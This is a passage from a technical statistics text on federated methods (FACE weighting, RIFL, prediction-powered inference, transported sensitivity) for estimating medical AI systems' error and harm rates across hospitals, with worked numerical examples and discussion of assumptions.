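$$(1-\eta)^2v_T+\eta^2v_k+c\,\eta\,\hat\delta_k^2,$$

where $v_T$ and $v_k$ are the two variances and $c$ is $\lambda$ rescaled for the sample size. The solution is

$$\eta=\frac{v_T-\tfrac12\,c\,\hat\delta_k^2}{v_T+v_k},$$

or zero if that is negative. With $c=0$ this is inverse-variance weighting. With $c=1$, a source loses all its weight once it differs from the target by more than 1.41 of the target's standard errors, which for B is 2.7 points. C differs by 2.8 points, so its weight is zero, however many cases its staff checked. A doesn't differ at all and keeps half the weight.

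So a lot depends on $\lambda$. Han and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, trying several values on part of the data and keeping the one that does best on the rest. The criterion they print in the FACE paper includes the variance of the combined estimate but not the disagreement between sites. Taken literally, it would favour a weak penalty, because penalizing a source generally raises the variance. It seems safer for an audit to fix $\lambda$ in advance and report how the answer changes with it.

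### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Han and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, under A1 to A7 and some technical conditions, the combined treatment effect estimate calculated with these weights converges to the target's true effect and follows a normal distribution in large samples, with a variance that the analyst can estimate consistently. This variance is no larger than that of the target's own estimate, and it is strictly smaller if some source site gives a consistent estimate and is "informative". A source is informative if the error in the target's own estimate is correlated with the adjustment the source supplies. For independent estimates, that holds whenever the best combination gives the source some weight.

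If A1 to A7 held at every site, there would be no unsuitable sites to screen out. The proof covers a more useful situation. Han and colleagues let some sources fail, set those sources' ideal weights to zero, and show that the remaining combination behaves well. They then use two lemmas from the FACE paper to argue that the estimated weights approach the ideal ones, and that estimating them adds negligible uncertainty. (Anyone implementing this should take the variance from the appendix. The formula in the main text leaves out the covariance that arises because every source estimate uses the target's patients, though in the example here the omission hardly matters.)

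The target's own estimate has to be right, because the method compares every other site's estimate with it. Suppose reviewers at B, the target, miss half of the AI's errors, so that B's estimate is 3.1%. The method then penalizes A's correct estimate of 6.2% but barely penalizes C's incorrect estimate of 3.4%.

The guarantee also applies only in the limit of many records, and a hospital with 160 checked cases is far from that limit. The FACE theory holds the number of sites and the size of each site's bias fixed as records accumulate, so any bias eventually becomes obvious.

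### When the patients differ

Weighting can correct for covariate shift, but it uses up data. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of cases divided by the mean squared weight when the weights average 1. To stand in for B, 80% of A's patients get a weight of 0.375 and 20% get 3.5. The mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.56, so if A checked all 1,000 of its patients' cases, they would count as about 390 for B. The approximation treats outcomes as equally variable in every group. Here the AI errs more often on older patients, who also carry the large weights, and a direct calculation gives about 320.

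The loss grows quickly as the hospitals become less alike. If only 2% of A's patients were 65 or over, each of those patients would need a weight of 35, and the same 1,000 cases would count as about 41.

If A had no older patients to weight, its records would put no limit on the AI's error rate among B's older patients, so B's overall rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 70.6%. An outcome model could extrapolate from younger patients, but then the answer for 70% of B's patients would come from the model's assumed shape. It would be better to narrow the target population to B's patients under 65, or to find another hospital that treats older patients. If that hospital treated only older patients, neither it nor A could estimate B's overall rate alone. They would have to combine their risk models before estimating it, as CLB-AIPW does.

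Missing overlap can go unnoticed when the target hospital sends only averages. Suppose A's patients are all between 40 and 64, while half of the target B's patients are 40 and half are 80. B's average age is 60, and A can match it by giving extra weight to its patients in their early sixties, even though A has nobody near 80. B could reveal this gap by also sending counts by age band.

### When the care or the records differ

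Hospitals with identical patients can have different harm rates. At one, a radiologist reads every scan within the hour and catches most of the AI's misses, while at another no one reviews the AI's output until morning. Hospitals may also count harms differently. One might count a missed fracture only if the patient needed surgery, or look for injuries for 7 days while another looks for 30. If 40% of the injuries found within 30 days come to light after the first week, the hospital with the shorter follow-up will report a rate 40% lower than it would with 30 days of follow-up.

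All of these break exchangeability across sites. Reweighting can't fix this, because it changes how much each kind of patient counts but leaves their outcomes unchanged. Inconsistent coding of covariates causes a similar problem. If hospital A identifies diabetes from blood tests and hospital B from billing codes, the weights match two different groups of people.

Hospitals can agree on a definition of harm and a follow-up period before an audit starts. Differences in care are harder to record, so detecting them depends largely on the penalized regression, which responds only to their net effect. A source with worse scanners and shorter follow-up could match B's harm rate by coincidence, and the penalty would not reduce its weight.

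### Too few cases to judge the sources

In a real audit, the estimated difference between C and B varies by chance, with a mean of 2.8 points and a standard error of 2.0. If the estimates are normally distributed and $c$ stays at 1, C loses all its weight in only about 52% of audits. The same rule would remove A, which has no bias, in 32% of audits.

This makes the reported interval unreliable, because the ordinary formula treats the final weights as if they had been fixed beforehand. If C is B's only source, a "95%" upper limit calculated this way falls below B's true rate in nearly a third of audits instead of 5%. The failures are concentrated in audits where B happens to find few errors. B's estimate is then too low and close to C's, so C gets most of the weight and does little to correct it.

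B would have to check about 870 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting C's bias with a conventional test. By then, B's own standard error would be 0.8 points, and it would need C's data much less. Bias is even harder to detect when harms are rare. If the harm rate is 0.4% at B and C's records imply 0.1%, there is a 53% chance that B will find no injuries in 160 cases, which would make C's figure look slightly too high.

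In the FACE paper, Han and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably detect a site whose bias is about as large as the sampling error, and that keeping such a site can make the confidence interval miss the true value too often. One of their two remedies penalizes only disagreements above a threshold, which makes the weights more stable. They expect this remedy to give reasonable coverage if the total bias it lets through is smaller than the standard deviation.

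Their other remedy is to recalculate the combined estimate for every plausible set of site estimates and variances, and report the whole range. This accounts for chance in the choice of sites but widens the interval, and it doesn't remove bias that remains after weighting. Suppose C's records implied 4.8% for B, which is 1.4 points too low. Even if B knew the size of the disagreement exactly, the formula with $c=1$ would give C about 65% of the weight and lower the estimate by 0.9 points.

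### Why borrowing needs an assumption

There is a general reason to doubt that a cleverer choice of weights could fix this. Imagine that B's true rate is 6.2% and a source site's records correctly imply 6.2%. The source's data would look exactly the same if B's true rate were 9% and the source were 2.8 points too low. Only B's own cases can distinguish the two. So if an upper limit has to hold 95% of the time *whatever* the source's bias, B can do no better than the limit from its own cases, which here is 9.3%. (For two-sided intervals the same argument leaves room for a slight improvement.)

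Borrowing can therefore tighten a certificate only with an added assumption about the sources, such as a cap on their bias. If experts could defend the claim that C's figure for B is off by at most 3 points, C's records alone would give an upper limit of 3.4 + 3 + 0.9 = 7.3%, which is well below 9.3% and still above the true rate.

Methods that use the data to set how much to borrow make no such claim up front, and Li and Duan criticise them for it. They write that these methods typically produce "irregular" estimators, whose errors behave very differently after a small change in the true bias, and which can do poorly in small samples. In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe another such method, FedSIM, which also has a large-sample guarantee against negative transfer. They caution that guarantees for this group of methods typically depend on conditions on heterogeneity and overlap that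 may not hold at every site.

### Assuming that most sites agree

*Robust Inference for Federated Meta-Learning* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces RIFL, a method designed for inference after choosing sites. RIFL assumes that more than half of the sites share exactly the same true value, but nobody has to know which ones. The other sites can differ by any amount.

Each site sends its estimate and standard error, and RIFL compares every pair. With $L$ sites and a single number to estimate, two sites count as agreeing if

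$$\frac{|\hat\beta_l-\hat\beta_k|}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_l^2+\hat\sigma_k^2}}\le z_{0.05/[L(L-1)]},$$

where the right-hand side is a normal quantile adjusted for the number of comparisons. In the simplest version, RIFL keeps each site that agrees with more than half of all the sites, itself included. A resampling step then produces an interval that allows for mistakes in the vote.

That allowance matters because the vote is lenient. With ten sites, the threshold is 3.26 standard errors, so A and B would count as agreeing unless their estimates differed by at least 8.8 points. Small hospitals will nearly always appear to agree. Most earlier methods required perfect separation between good and bad sites, but Guo and colleagues prove that RIFL's interval stays valid without it. They also prove that the interval can be as short as one from an analyst who knew the right sites in advance. These results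 don't contradict the argument about B and its source, because they depend on the majority rule, which is itself a strong assumption about bias.

The main drawback of RIFL for an AI audit is that it estimates the majority's value. Each hospital would first have to reweight its results to B's patients, so that all of them were estimating the same rate. Suppose nine hospitals do this and agree on 6.2%, but B has older scanners and a true rate of 9.0%. RIFL's interval would be valid for 6.2% but wrong for B. The majority's rate might still suit a regulator who wants to know how a product performs at most hospitals. Unlike the penalized regression, RIFL also works when the target has checked no cases. However, it requires most hospitals to share exactly the same rate, which is hard to believe, and small differences among the majority would be as hard to detect with RIFL as with other methods.

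### Assuming that only the effect carries over

The weaker condition described earlier requires only the treatment's effect to match across sites. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* extends this condition from differences in risk to other measures, mainly the risk ratio.

The choice of measure can change the answer. In the earlier example, using the AI raised the injury rate from 1% to 2% at A and from 3% to 4% at B. The difference is one percentage point at both, but the ratio is 2 at A and 1.33 at B. An analyst who applied A's difference to B would correctly predict 4%, while one who applied A's ratio would predict 6%. Relying on the weaker condition also reduces precision. When similar patients do have the same outcomes everywhere, an estimator that relies only on equal effects has a larger minimum variance than one that uses the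 full assumption.

The paper calls its estimators multiply robust because they stay consistent when certain combinations of nuisance functions are wrong. Han and colleagues use the term differently, for estimators with competing candidate models. With ten hospitals, the risk-ratio version has 30 nuisance functions: ten propensity scores, ten models of outcomes without treatment, nine density ratios and one model of the shared effect. If the effect model is right, the estimate is consistent as long as no hospital has both its propensity score and its outcome model wrong. If the effect model is wrong, all 29 of the others have to be right. The version that assumes equal outcomes depends just as heavily on its shared outcome model. The estimate is consistent whenever that model is right, even if all the other nuisance functions are wrong, but otherwise all the others have to be right.

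For sites that may violate the assumptions, the paper proposes post-federated weighting selection (PFWS). It begins with a penalized regression much like the one in FACE. The weights of unsuitable sites shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but they may not reach zero in a finite sample. PFWS therefore drops sites whose weights fall below a cut-off and recalculates an efficient estimate from the rest. It picks the cut-off that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error, using the target's own result in place of the true value.

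That criterion is fairly lenient. With one independent source, it keeps the source whenever the two estimates differ by less than 1.41 standard errors of their difference. For B and C this threshold is 2.8 points, equal to C's bias, so an audit using the same rule would keep C about half the time. The theorem for the final interval applies the formula for known suitable sites to whichever sites the procedure selected, with no allowance for the risk that the selection was wrong.

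### Modelling the difference

Li and Duan give up exchangeability and model how outcomes differ between sites. Their estimator, ECO-ATE, assumes that for each source site $s$

$$p(y\mid a,x,s)=w_s^*(y,a,x)\,p(y\mid a,x,T),$$

where $a$ is the treatment and $x$ the covariates. The analyst chooses the form of $w_s^*$ and the data determine its parameters. For a yes-or-no outcome, the parameters are shifts in the log odds, which could differ by age or diagnosis.

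ECO-ATE reaches the semiparametric efficiency bound if the assumed form is correct, the sites overlap sufficiently and the error in each nuisance estimate shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. An analyst with every record in one database could do no better in large samples. Under the same conditions, adding a source cannot introduce bias or increase the large-sample variance, however much its outcomes differ from the target's. The overlap condition covers outcomes as well as patients, so it fails if a kind of injury can happen at one site but never at the other.

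Each source site has to make an educated guess about the form of its shift. Li and Duan suggest that a site unsure of the form can include extra parameters, which reduces the gain from adding the site but never makes the result worse than it would be without the site.

For an AI's error rate, that caution could remove nearly all of the gain. Suppose the odds of an error at C are an unknown multiple of the odds at B, and that multiple is the same at every age. C's 1,000 cases then help to estimate how risk rises with age, but only B's cases can be used to estimate the overall level. If B checked a random sample, the fitted model will give almost exactly the error rate that B's staff found, and C will add almost nothing. Data from C could improve an estimate of a treatment effect more, because a shift that affects treated and untreated patients alike needn't hide the difference between them.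 For an error rate, C could help much more if the hospitals assumed that C differs from B only for certain patients, such as those with metal implants. The result would then depend on that assumption, and B's 160 cases would be of little use in testing it.

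## Turning the method to AI errors and harm

In most examples so far, the goal was to estimate the share of a hospital's cases in which the AI is wrong. But "harm rate" can mean several other things, and the available records can be better or worse. These differences lead to four statistical problems.

| Situation | What the hospitals estimate | What takes the place of treatment | What they have to assume |
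|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check every output | Error rate, or rate of injuries that follow the output | Nothing | Everyone checks by the same standard |
| Staff check some outputs | The same rates | Being checked | Checked and unchecked outputs with the same covariates have the same error rate |
| The target hospital has checked nothing | Error rate or sensitivity | Being at a source site | Exchangeability across sites |
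| The question is what harm the AI's use caused | Difference between two injury rates | Using the AI | Comparable patients went without the AI |

### When staff check every output

Some AI outputs routinely get an independent check. If a radiologist reports on every X-ray without seeing the AI's finding, every case has a verdict and no modeling is needed. Each hospital sends its numbers of cases and errors, and the coordinator adds them up.

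Counts are also enough for a target population with a different mix of patients, if the hospitals report them separately for each patient group, as in the two-hospital age example. This stops working once there are so many groups that most have almost no patients.

If the question is about last year's patients at these hospitals, the total is the answer and has no sampling error. The figure becomes uncertain when someone applies it to next year's patients.

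Injuries are harder to count this way than errors because some patients go to a different hospital when something goes wrong. A hospital that loses track of a fifth of its patients has checked only some of its cases for injuries.

### When staff check only some outputs

The doubly robust estimator described earlier can handle partial checking if "treatment" means that someone checked the case. It needs an outcome model, and a second AI model that cheaply grades every output may provide a good one. Treating its grades as the truth would bias the estimated error rate, but they still contain useful information.

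Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the grader's verdicts on all the outputs with human reviews of a random sample. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give this version for estimating an average:

$$\hat\theta=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i}_{\text{grader's rate}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{i\ \text{reviewed}}(Y_i-f_i)}_{\text{correction}}.$$

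Here $f_i$ is 1 if the grader flags output $i$ as an error, $Y_i$ is 1 if clinicians find an error, $n$ is the number of outputs and $n_r$ is the number that clinicians reviewed.

Suppose the grader flags 4.0% of 10,000 outputs. Clinicians review a random 500 and find 27 errors, or 5.4%. The grader flagged 22 of the same 500, or 4.4%, so it undercounts errors in the sample by 1.0 percentage point. The corrected rate is 4.0% + 1.0% = 5.0%. This is lower than the clinicians' 5.4% because their sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged outputs than the full 10,000.

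The formula is a special case of the doubly robust estimator in which the grader is the outcome model and every output has the same chance of review. Because the hospital sets that chance, the estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the grader is.

The gain in precision depends on how often the grader and the clinicians pick the same outputs. If 17 of the errors the clinicians found were also among the grader's 22 flags, the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 for the clinicians' reviews alone. Without the grader, the hospital would need about 800 reviews to do as well. But if the overlap was only 8, the corrected estimate would be *less* precise than the 500 reviews alone. When clinicians review a small share of the outputs, PPI helps only if

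$$\mathrm{Var}(f)<2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f).$$

A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by multiplying the grader's verdicts by the number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that minimizes the variance. When $\lambda=0$, the estimate doesn't use the grader's verdicts at all. In the example with an overlap of 17, $\lambda$ is about 0.71 and the estimate is 5.1%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to comparisons of machine-translation systems. It shows that the share of human reviews an automatic score can save is roughly the square of its correlation with the human scores. In the hospital example the correlation is 0.68, so with the best $\lambda$ the grader saves a little under half of the reviews. The method is less promising for rare harms, since 500 random reviews may contain no harm and would then provide very little information about what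 the grader misses.

### How the reviews can go wrong

PPI requires the grader to be trained on different records from the ones used to correct it. Song and colleagues call using the same records for both "double-dipping", and in their tests on housing-price data it made the intervals too narrow. A hospital could easily do this by accident. For example, if a vendor adjusts the grader's threshold until it agrees well with the 500 reviews, those reviews will understate the grader's error on other records.

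The basic formula also requires a random sample, but a hospital may prefer to review a larger share of the suspicious outputs. Suppose clinicians review 200 of the 400 flagged outputs and find 154 errors, then review 300 of the 9,600 others and find 6. The raw error rate among the reviewed outputs is 32%. Each reviewed flagged output represents 2 flagged outputs, and each reviewed unflagged output represents 32 unflagged ones, so the weighted total is 308 + 192 = 500 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 5.0%.

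Concentrating on flagged outputs does not make the estimate more precise here. The standard error is still about 0.8 points, nearly all of it from those 6 missed errors, each counted 32 times. Reviewing 56 flagged outputs and 444 others would lower it to about 0.7 points. A hospital that wants to estimate its error rate should therefore mostly review outputs that the grader passed, although reviewing flagged outputs finds more errors to fix.

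Weighting can't help if the outcome prompts the review, such as when clinicians recheck an output because the patient came back injured. Song and colleagues found that every method they tried was biased in this situation, including the plain average of the reviewed cases.

### Prediction-powered inference across hospitals

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Prediction-Powered Inference from Decentralized Data*, extend PPI to several sites. Each site calculates its own average prediction $\bar f_k$, its own correction $\hat\Delta_k$ and the variances of both. It sends these with its numbers of reviewed and unreviewed cases, and the coordinator computes

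$$\hat\theta=\sum_k p_k\,(\bar f_k+\hat\Delta_k),$$

where $p_k$ is site $k$'s share of all the cases. Suppose the hospital above, with its 10,000 outputs and corrected rate of 5.0%, joins a hospital with 30,000 outputs and a corrected rate of 3.4%. The combined rate is 0.25 × 5.0% + 0.75 × 3.4% = 3.8%.

The published interval treats all the reviews as one sample, which is a problem if some hospitals review a larger share of their outputs than others. Suppose the larger hospital did only 100 of the 600 reviews, and its corrections vary from case to case as much as the smaller hospital's. Those 100 reviews carry three quarters of the weight in the estimate, so the true standard error is about 1.3 points. The published formula gives 0.7 because it divides by all 600 reviews. The coordinator can fix this by calculating the variance of each hospital's estimate and summing them with weights $p_k^2$.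 If every hospital reviews the same share of its outputs, the published interval is instead slightly too wide, because it counts differences between hospitals as sampling error.

Luo and colleagues also have the sites train the prediction model together on their own records. The steps they describe don't set aside separate labelled records for the correction, so an audit that followed them literally would risk using the same records both to train the model and to compute the correction. Hospitals can avoid this by using a grader that someone else has already trained.

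The method estimates the average rate over all participating hospitals' outputs. To estimate the rate for one target hospital, each source hospital would still have to reweight its cases to resemble the target's patients.

### When reviewers apply different standards

PPI corrects the grader towards whatever the local clinicians decide, so it can't correct the clinicians' own mistakes. Suppose the AI's true error rate is 5% at two hospitals. Reviewers at one catch 95% of the errors and wrongly fault 0.5% of the correct outputs, so they report 5.2%. Reviewers at the other catch 80% and wrongly fault 2%, so they report 5.9%. The reports are close because missed errors and false alarms partly cancel out. At a true rate of 0.5%, the same reviewers would report 1.0% and 2.4%. When errors are rare, nearly all the outputs are correct, so even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms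 than there are real errors to catch.

Gao and colleagues mention a related correction from 1978, by Rogan and Gladen, that applies if the hospital knows how its reviewers err:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

For the second hospital, this formula gives (5.9 − 2)/(80 − 2), or 5.0%. When errors are rare, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the true error rate is 0.5% and the hospital believes its reviewers' false-alarm rate is 1.5% when it is really 2%, the formula gives 1.1%, more than twice the true rate.

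A network of hospitals could measure these differences without moving patient records by having all its reviewers grade the same set of public or invented cases. It could also appoint a shared panel to re-read a random sample of each hospital's reviewed outputs on that hospital's computers. The PPI formula then applies again, with the local reviewers in place of the grader and the panel in place of the clinicians. Suppose local reviewers fault 5.9% of 2,000 outputs. The panel re-reads 400 of them and faults 5.0%, while the local reviewers had faulted 6.0% of the same 400. Subtracting the difference of 1.0 percentage point from 5.9% gives a corrected rate of 4.9%.

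If all the hospitals use the same automated grader, a large difference between their corrections is a warning sign. The reviewers may differ, or the grader may work less well on some hospitals' patients, but we can't tell which from the difference alone.

Stand-ins for a reviewer's verdict, such as billing codes, have the same weakness. *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (2022) warns that errors in such labels can bias a model's estimated accuracy. Hospitals may also measure the covariates differently. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes work by Pajouheshnia and colleagues showing that such differences change how well a model for predicting deep vein blood clots separates high-risk from low-risk patients.

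### When the target hospital has checked nothing

A hospital that has just installed an AI system has patient records, but no one has checked which of the system's outputs are wrong, so its error rate there has to be estimated using data from other hospitals. Statisticians have studied this problem for prediction models in general, mostly with all the records in one place.

*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) defines a "prediction error modifier" as a covariate associated with the size of a model's errors, as age was in the two-hospital example. These are the covariates an analyst has to adjust for.

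*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) gives a doubly robust estimator of a model's average loss in the target population. If the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. The estimator has the same structure as the source-site estimator of Han and colleagues, but needs only a loss model and a model of which population each patient comes from. It doesn't need the other two nuisance functions because the source has outcomes for every case and records the same covariates as the target.

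### Transporting sensitivity

Hospitals often care more about sensitivity than about the overall error rate. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the AI flags, and the AI misses the rest. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because both the number of patients with the disease and the number of those whom the AI flags are unknown at the target.

Suppose the AI looks for fractures. Hospital A has 1,000 patients, and it has checked all of them. The AI flags 24 of the 32 younger patients with fractures and 10 of the 20 older ones, which is 34 of 52, or 65%. Weighting A's patients to B's age mix, by 0.375 and 3.5 as before, turns these into 9 of 12 and 35 of 70. The AI's sensitivity at B is then 44 of 82, or 54%. (Averaging the two age groups' sensitivities by B's patient numbers would give 57.5%, which is wrong because older patients have more of the fractures.)

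Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance*, give a doubly robust version:

$$\hat\psi=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}F_i\,\hat m(X_i)+\sum_{i\in S}\hat w(X_i)\,F_i\{Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\}}{\sum_{i\in T}\hat m(X_i)+\sum_{i\in S}\hat w(X_i)\{Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\}}.$$

$T$ is the set of the target's patients, and $S$ is the set of all the sources' patients pooled. $F_i$ is 1 if the AI flags patient $i$, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the patient has the disease. The outcome model $\hat m$ predicts the risk of disease, and $\hat w$ is the estimated odds that a patient with given covariates comes from the target. The numerator estimates how many of the target's diseased patients the AI flags, and the denominator estimates how many diseased patients the target has. The ratio is consistent if either $\hat m$ or $\hat w$ is right.

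Suppose the outcome model is bad and sets $\hat m$ to 5% for everyone. Suppose also that B has 1,000 patients and the AI flags 85 of them. The numerator starts at 85 × 5% = 4.25, and the weighted correction adds 39.75 to make 44. The denominator starts at 1,000 × 5% = 50, and the correction adds 32 to make 82. The estimate is 44/82, which is again 54%.

The method's two main assumptions, exchangeability and overlap, are standard, but they apply to the source sites taken together instead of to each one separately. This makes overlap easier to satisfy. If one hospital treats only younger patients and another only older ones, together they cover both groups.

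The covariates in the formula also have to determine whether the AI flags a patient. An AI that reads X-rays uses the whole image, which is too much to put in a regression, but we can include the AI's score as a covariate instead. Exchangeability then requires that patients with the same score and other covariates have the same probability of a fracture at every hospital. This could well fail if some hospitals use older scanners.

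### A lung-cancer example

Steingrimsson, Wen and their colleagues tested a model that predicts whether someone will be diagnosed with lung cancer within six years. They built it on half the participants from one large American screening trial. The source data came from the other half and from 17,639 people in a second trial. The target population was everyone in the United States who met the first trial's entry criteria. They represented this population with 219 people from a national health survey.

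| Measure | Transported to the target (standard error) | Trials pooled, no adjustment (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% (2.9) | 61.3% (1.2) |
| Specificity | 40.8% (4.6) | 67.3% (2.9) |
| Area under the curve | 0.689 (0.016) | 0.700 (0.006) |

Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the model doesn't flag. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it.

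Someone who relied on the pooled trials would think the model misses 39% of cancers and wrongly flags 33% of people without cancer. When transported to the survey population, the figures are 16% and 59%. They probably differ because the survey participants were sicker than the trial volunteers. About 20% had diabetes, compared with 9% in the trials, and 28% had heart disease, compared with 12% or 13%. A model that uses these covariates would put more of the survey participants above a fixed cut-off, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. The area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, hardly changed.

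Estimates from weighting alone and from the outcome model alone were similar to the doubly robust ones. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the models, but it isn't evidence for exchangeability, because all three estimators assume it. The analysis also had no cancer diagnoses from the survey participants, so it couldn't test whether 84% was right.

### How much the answer depends on exchangeability

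Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, show how to vary the exchangeability assumption. ("Sensitivity analysis" means checking how an answer responds to an assumption and has nothing to do with a test's sensitivity.) For a yes-or-no outcome, their model multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every kind of patient:

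$$\text{odds of disease in the target}=e^{\gamma}\times\text{odds of disease in the source}.$$

Exchangeability is the case $\gamma=0$. Nobody has checked the target's cases, so the data can't determine $\gamma$, and the analyst tries a range of values.

In the fracture example, exchangeability implies that 8.2% of B's patients have fractures and that the AI flags 54% of them. If the odds of a fracture are twice as high at B as at A for similar patients, the AI's sensitivity at B falls to 44%, because many of the extra fractures are in patients the AI doesn't flag. If the odds are half as high at B, the sensitivity rises to 60%.

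The overall fracture rate among B's patients can narrow this range. Doubling the odds implies that 13% of them have fractures. If a regional registry shows a rate near 13%, doubling is about right, provided the odds differ by the same factor for everyone. B can use this overall rate without knowing which of its patients had fractures.

The 2023 paper applies this to patients who had coronary surgery. The model predicted death within ten years and was evaluated by its Brier risk, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 is perfect). The source was patients outside the trial, whose ten-year mortality was 18.6%, and the target was the trial's surgery patients. As the assumed mortality in the target went from half of 18.6% to double, a range the outcome data could not rule out, the estimated Brier risk rose from 0.11 to 0.27.

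Data from several source hospitals allow a partial check of the assumptions. After adjustment, all the sources should give the same figure for the target, and if they don't, at least one assumption is wrong. Steingrimsson, Wen and their colleagues point out that it's impossible to tell from the data which one. Agreement is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, since all the sources could differ from the target in the same way.

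### Steps towards a federated version

The sensitivity estimator needs individual records from every source and the target. Its paper says a version for summary data would be useful, and several other papers have done parts of this.

El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, come closest. They reweight one site's records to match a summary table published by another site, then measure the model's performance on the reweighted records, as they explain in *Call for collaborators*, a post on a health-data research network's forum. Han and colleagues similarly find density ratios from a target's averages, but El-Hay and Yanover's method has no outcome model to correct the weights if they are wrong.

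El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025), in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, tested the approach on several prediction tasks. In 95% of their tests, the estimated area under the curve was within 0.03 of the true value, and the estimated calibration, which compares average predicted risk with the actual rate, was within 0.08. An error of 0.08 would be serious if it carried over to a harm rate, since most harm rates are far below 8%.

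An estimator can also be doubly robust when the target shares only summary statistics. *Semi-supervised inference using unlabeled summary statistics* (2024) uses such statistics to estimate a treatment effect in a population without outcome data. The estimate is consistent if either an outcome model or a model of who has outcome data is correct. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines density-ratio weights with predicted outcomes to estimate accuracy measures for a target without labels.

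There doesn't seem to be a published federated version of the doubly robust sensitivity estimator, though the arithmetic should be easy to federate. A could send its fitted outcome model to B, and B could return the predicted number of fractures among flagged patients and among all patients, which are 4.25 and 50 in the example. A would calculate the two weighted corrections, 39.75 and 32, and the coordinator would add each correction to its matching sum and divide the first total by the second. It would be harder to get a reliable interval for the ratio when there are few fractures, and to find a rule for deciding which source hospitals to trust when the target has no result of its own to compare them with.

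Like borrowing in general, that rule requires an assumption. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) uses many sites' average losses to bound a model's performance at unseen sites, and notes that this is impossible without assuming some connection between the two groups of sites.

### When an alert changes the outcome

So far we have assumed that the AI's output doesn't affect whether it turns out to be right. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that finds fractures, because treating a fracture doesn't erase it from the X-ray, but it is a bad one for an AI that predicts something doctors can prevent.

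Suppose an AI flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop sepsis. Without treatment, 60 of the flagged patients and 15 of the other 900 would develop it, so the AI's sensitivity is 60/75, or 80%. If nurses act on every alert and prevent 40 of the 60 cases, the records show sepsis in 20 flagged patients and 15 others. The 40 correct alerts that led nurses to prevent sepsis look like false alarms, and the AI's sensitivity appears to be 20/35, or 57%.

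Better care lowers the AI's apparent sensitivity, which would be 25% at a hospital whose nurses prevent 55 of the 60 cases. A comparison across hospitals could penalise the ones that respond best. Weighting by age or diagnosis wouldn't help, because similar patients have different outcomes at different hospitals.

In *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025) estimate how a model would perform if everyone received the same specified treatment, such as none. They apply this to a model of cardiovascular risk for people who don't take statins, using data in which some people started taking them. The estimator is again doubly robust and combines a model of the prediction loss with a model of who gets treated. They suggest that weighting alone may be preferable when the outcome is very rare or the analyst knows a lot about how people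 came to be treated.

In the sepsis example, suppose nurses left a random 20 of the 100 flagged patients untreated, and 12 of them developed sepsis. Each of the 20 stands for five patients, which gives the correct figure of 60 cases in 100. If the nurses instead left patients untreated because they looked well, the 20 would be healthier than the rest, and the estimate would be too low unless the records captured how the patients looked. If the nurses treated all 100, there would be no untreated patients to learn from.

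This is easiest to avoid before the AI goes live. A hospital can run the system for a few months without showing anyone its predictions, then compare them with what happens under ordinary care. Once the alerts are on, a panel could judge each one on the evidence available at the time, but its members would have to estimate what would have happened without treatment.

### Harm that the AI's use caused

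When the method is used to estimate the harm an AI system causes, the treatment is use of the system and the outcome is injury. The target is the average treatment effect, which Han and colleagues designed their estimator for, so the method needs less adaptation than it does for error rates. But it requires injury rates both with and without the AI.

A hospital can have current patients both with and without the AI by introducing it in randomly chosen wards or weeks. If the target site switches every patient over on the same day, it has no current patients without the AI and can't produce its own estimate. It could compare this year's patients with last year's, but then any other change, such as extra night nurses, would count as an effect of the AI.

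Using other hospitals' records to fill in the missing half of the comparison is also risky. In an earlier example, the AI raised the injury rate from 1% to 2% at hospital A and from 3% to 4% at hospital B, among similar patients. Suppose A uses the AI on everyone and B uses it on no one. The records then show a 2% injury rate with the AI and 3% without it, so the AI seems to prevent one injury per 100 patients when it actually causes one. The weaker form of exchangeability can't help, because neither hospital has measured an effect.

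Even a well-designed comparison would need about 43,000 patients with the AI and 43,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in injuries from 1.0% to 1.2% with a conventional test. This is a strong reason to combine results across hospitals, as long as each hospital has patients in both groups.

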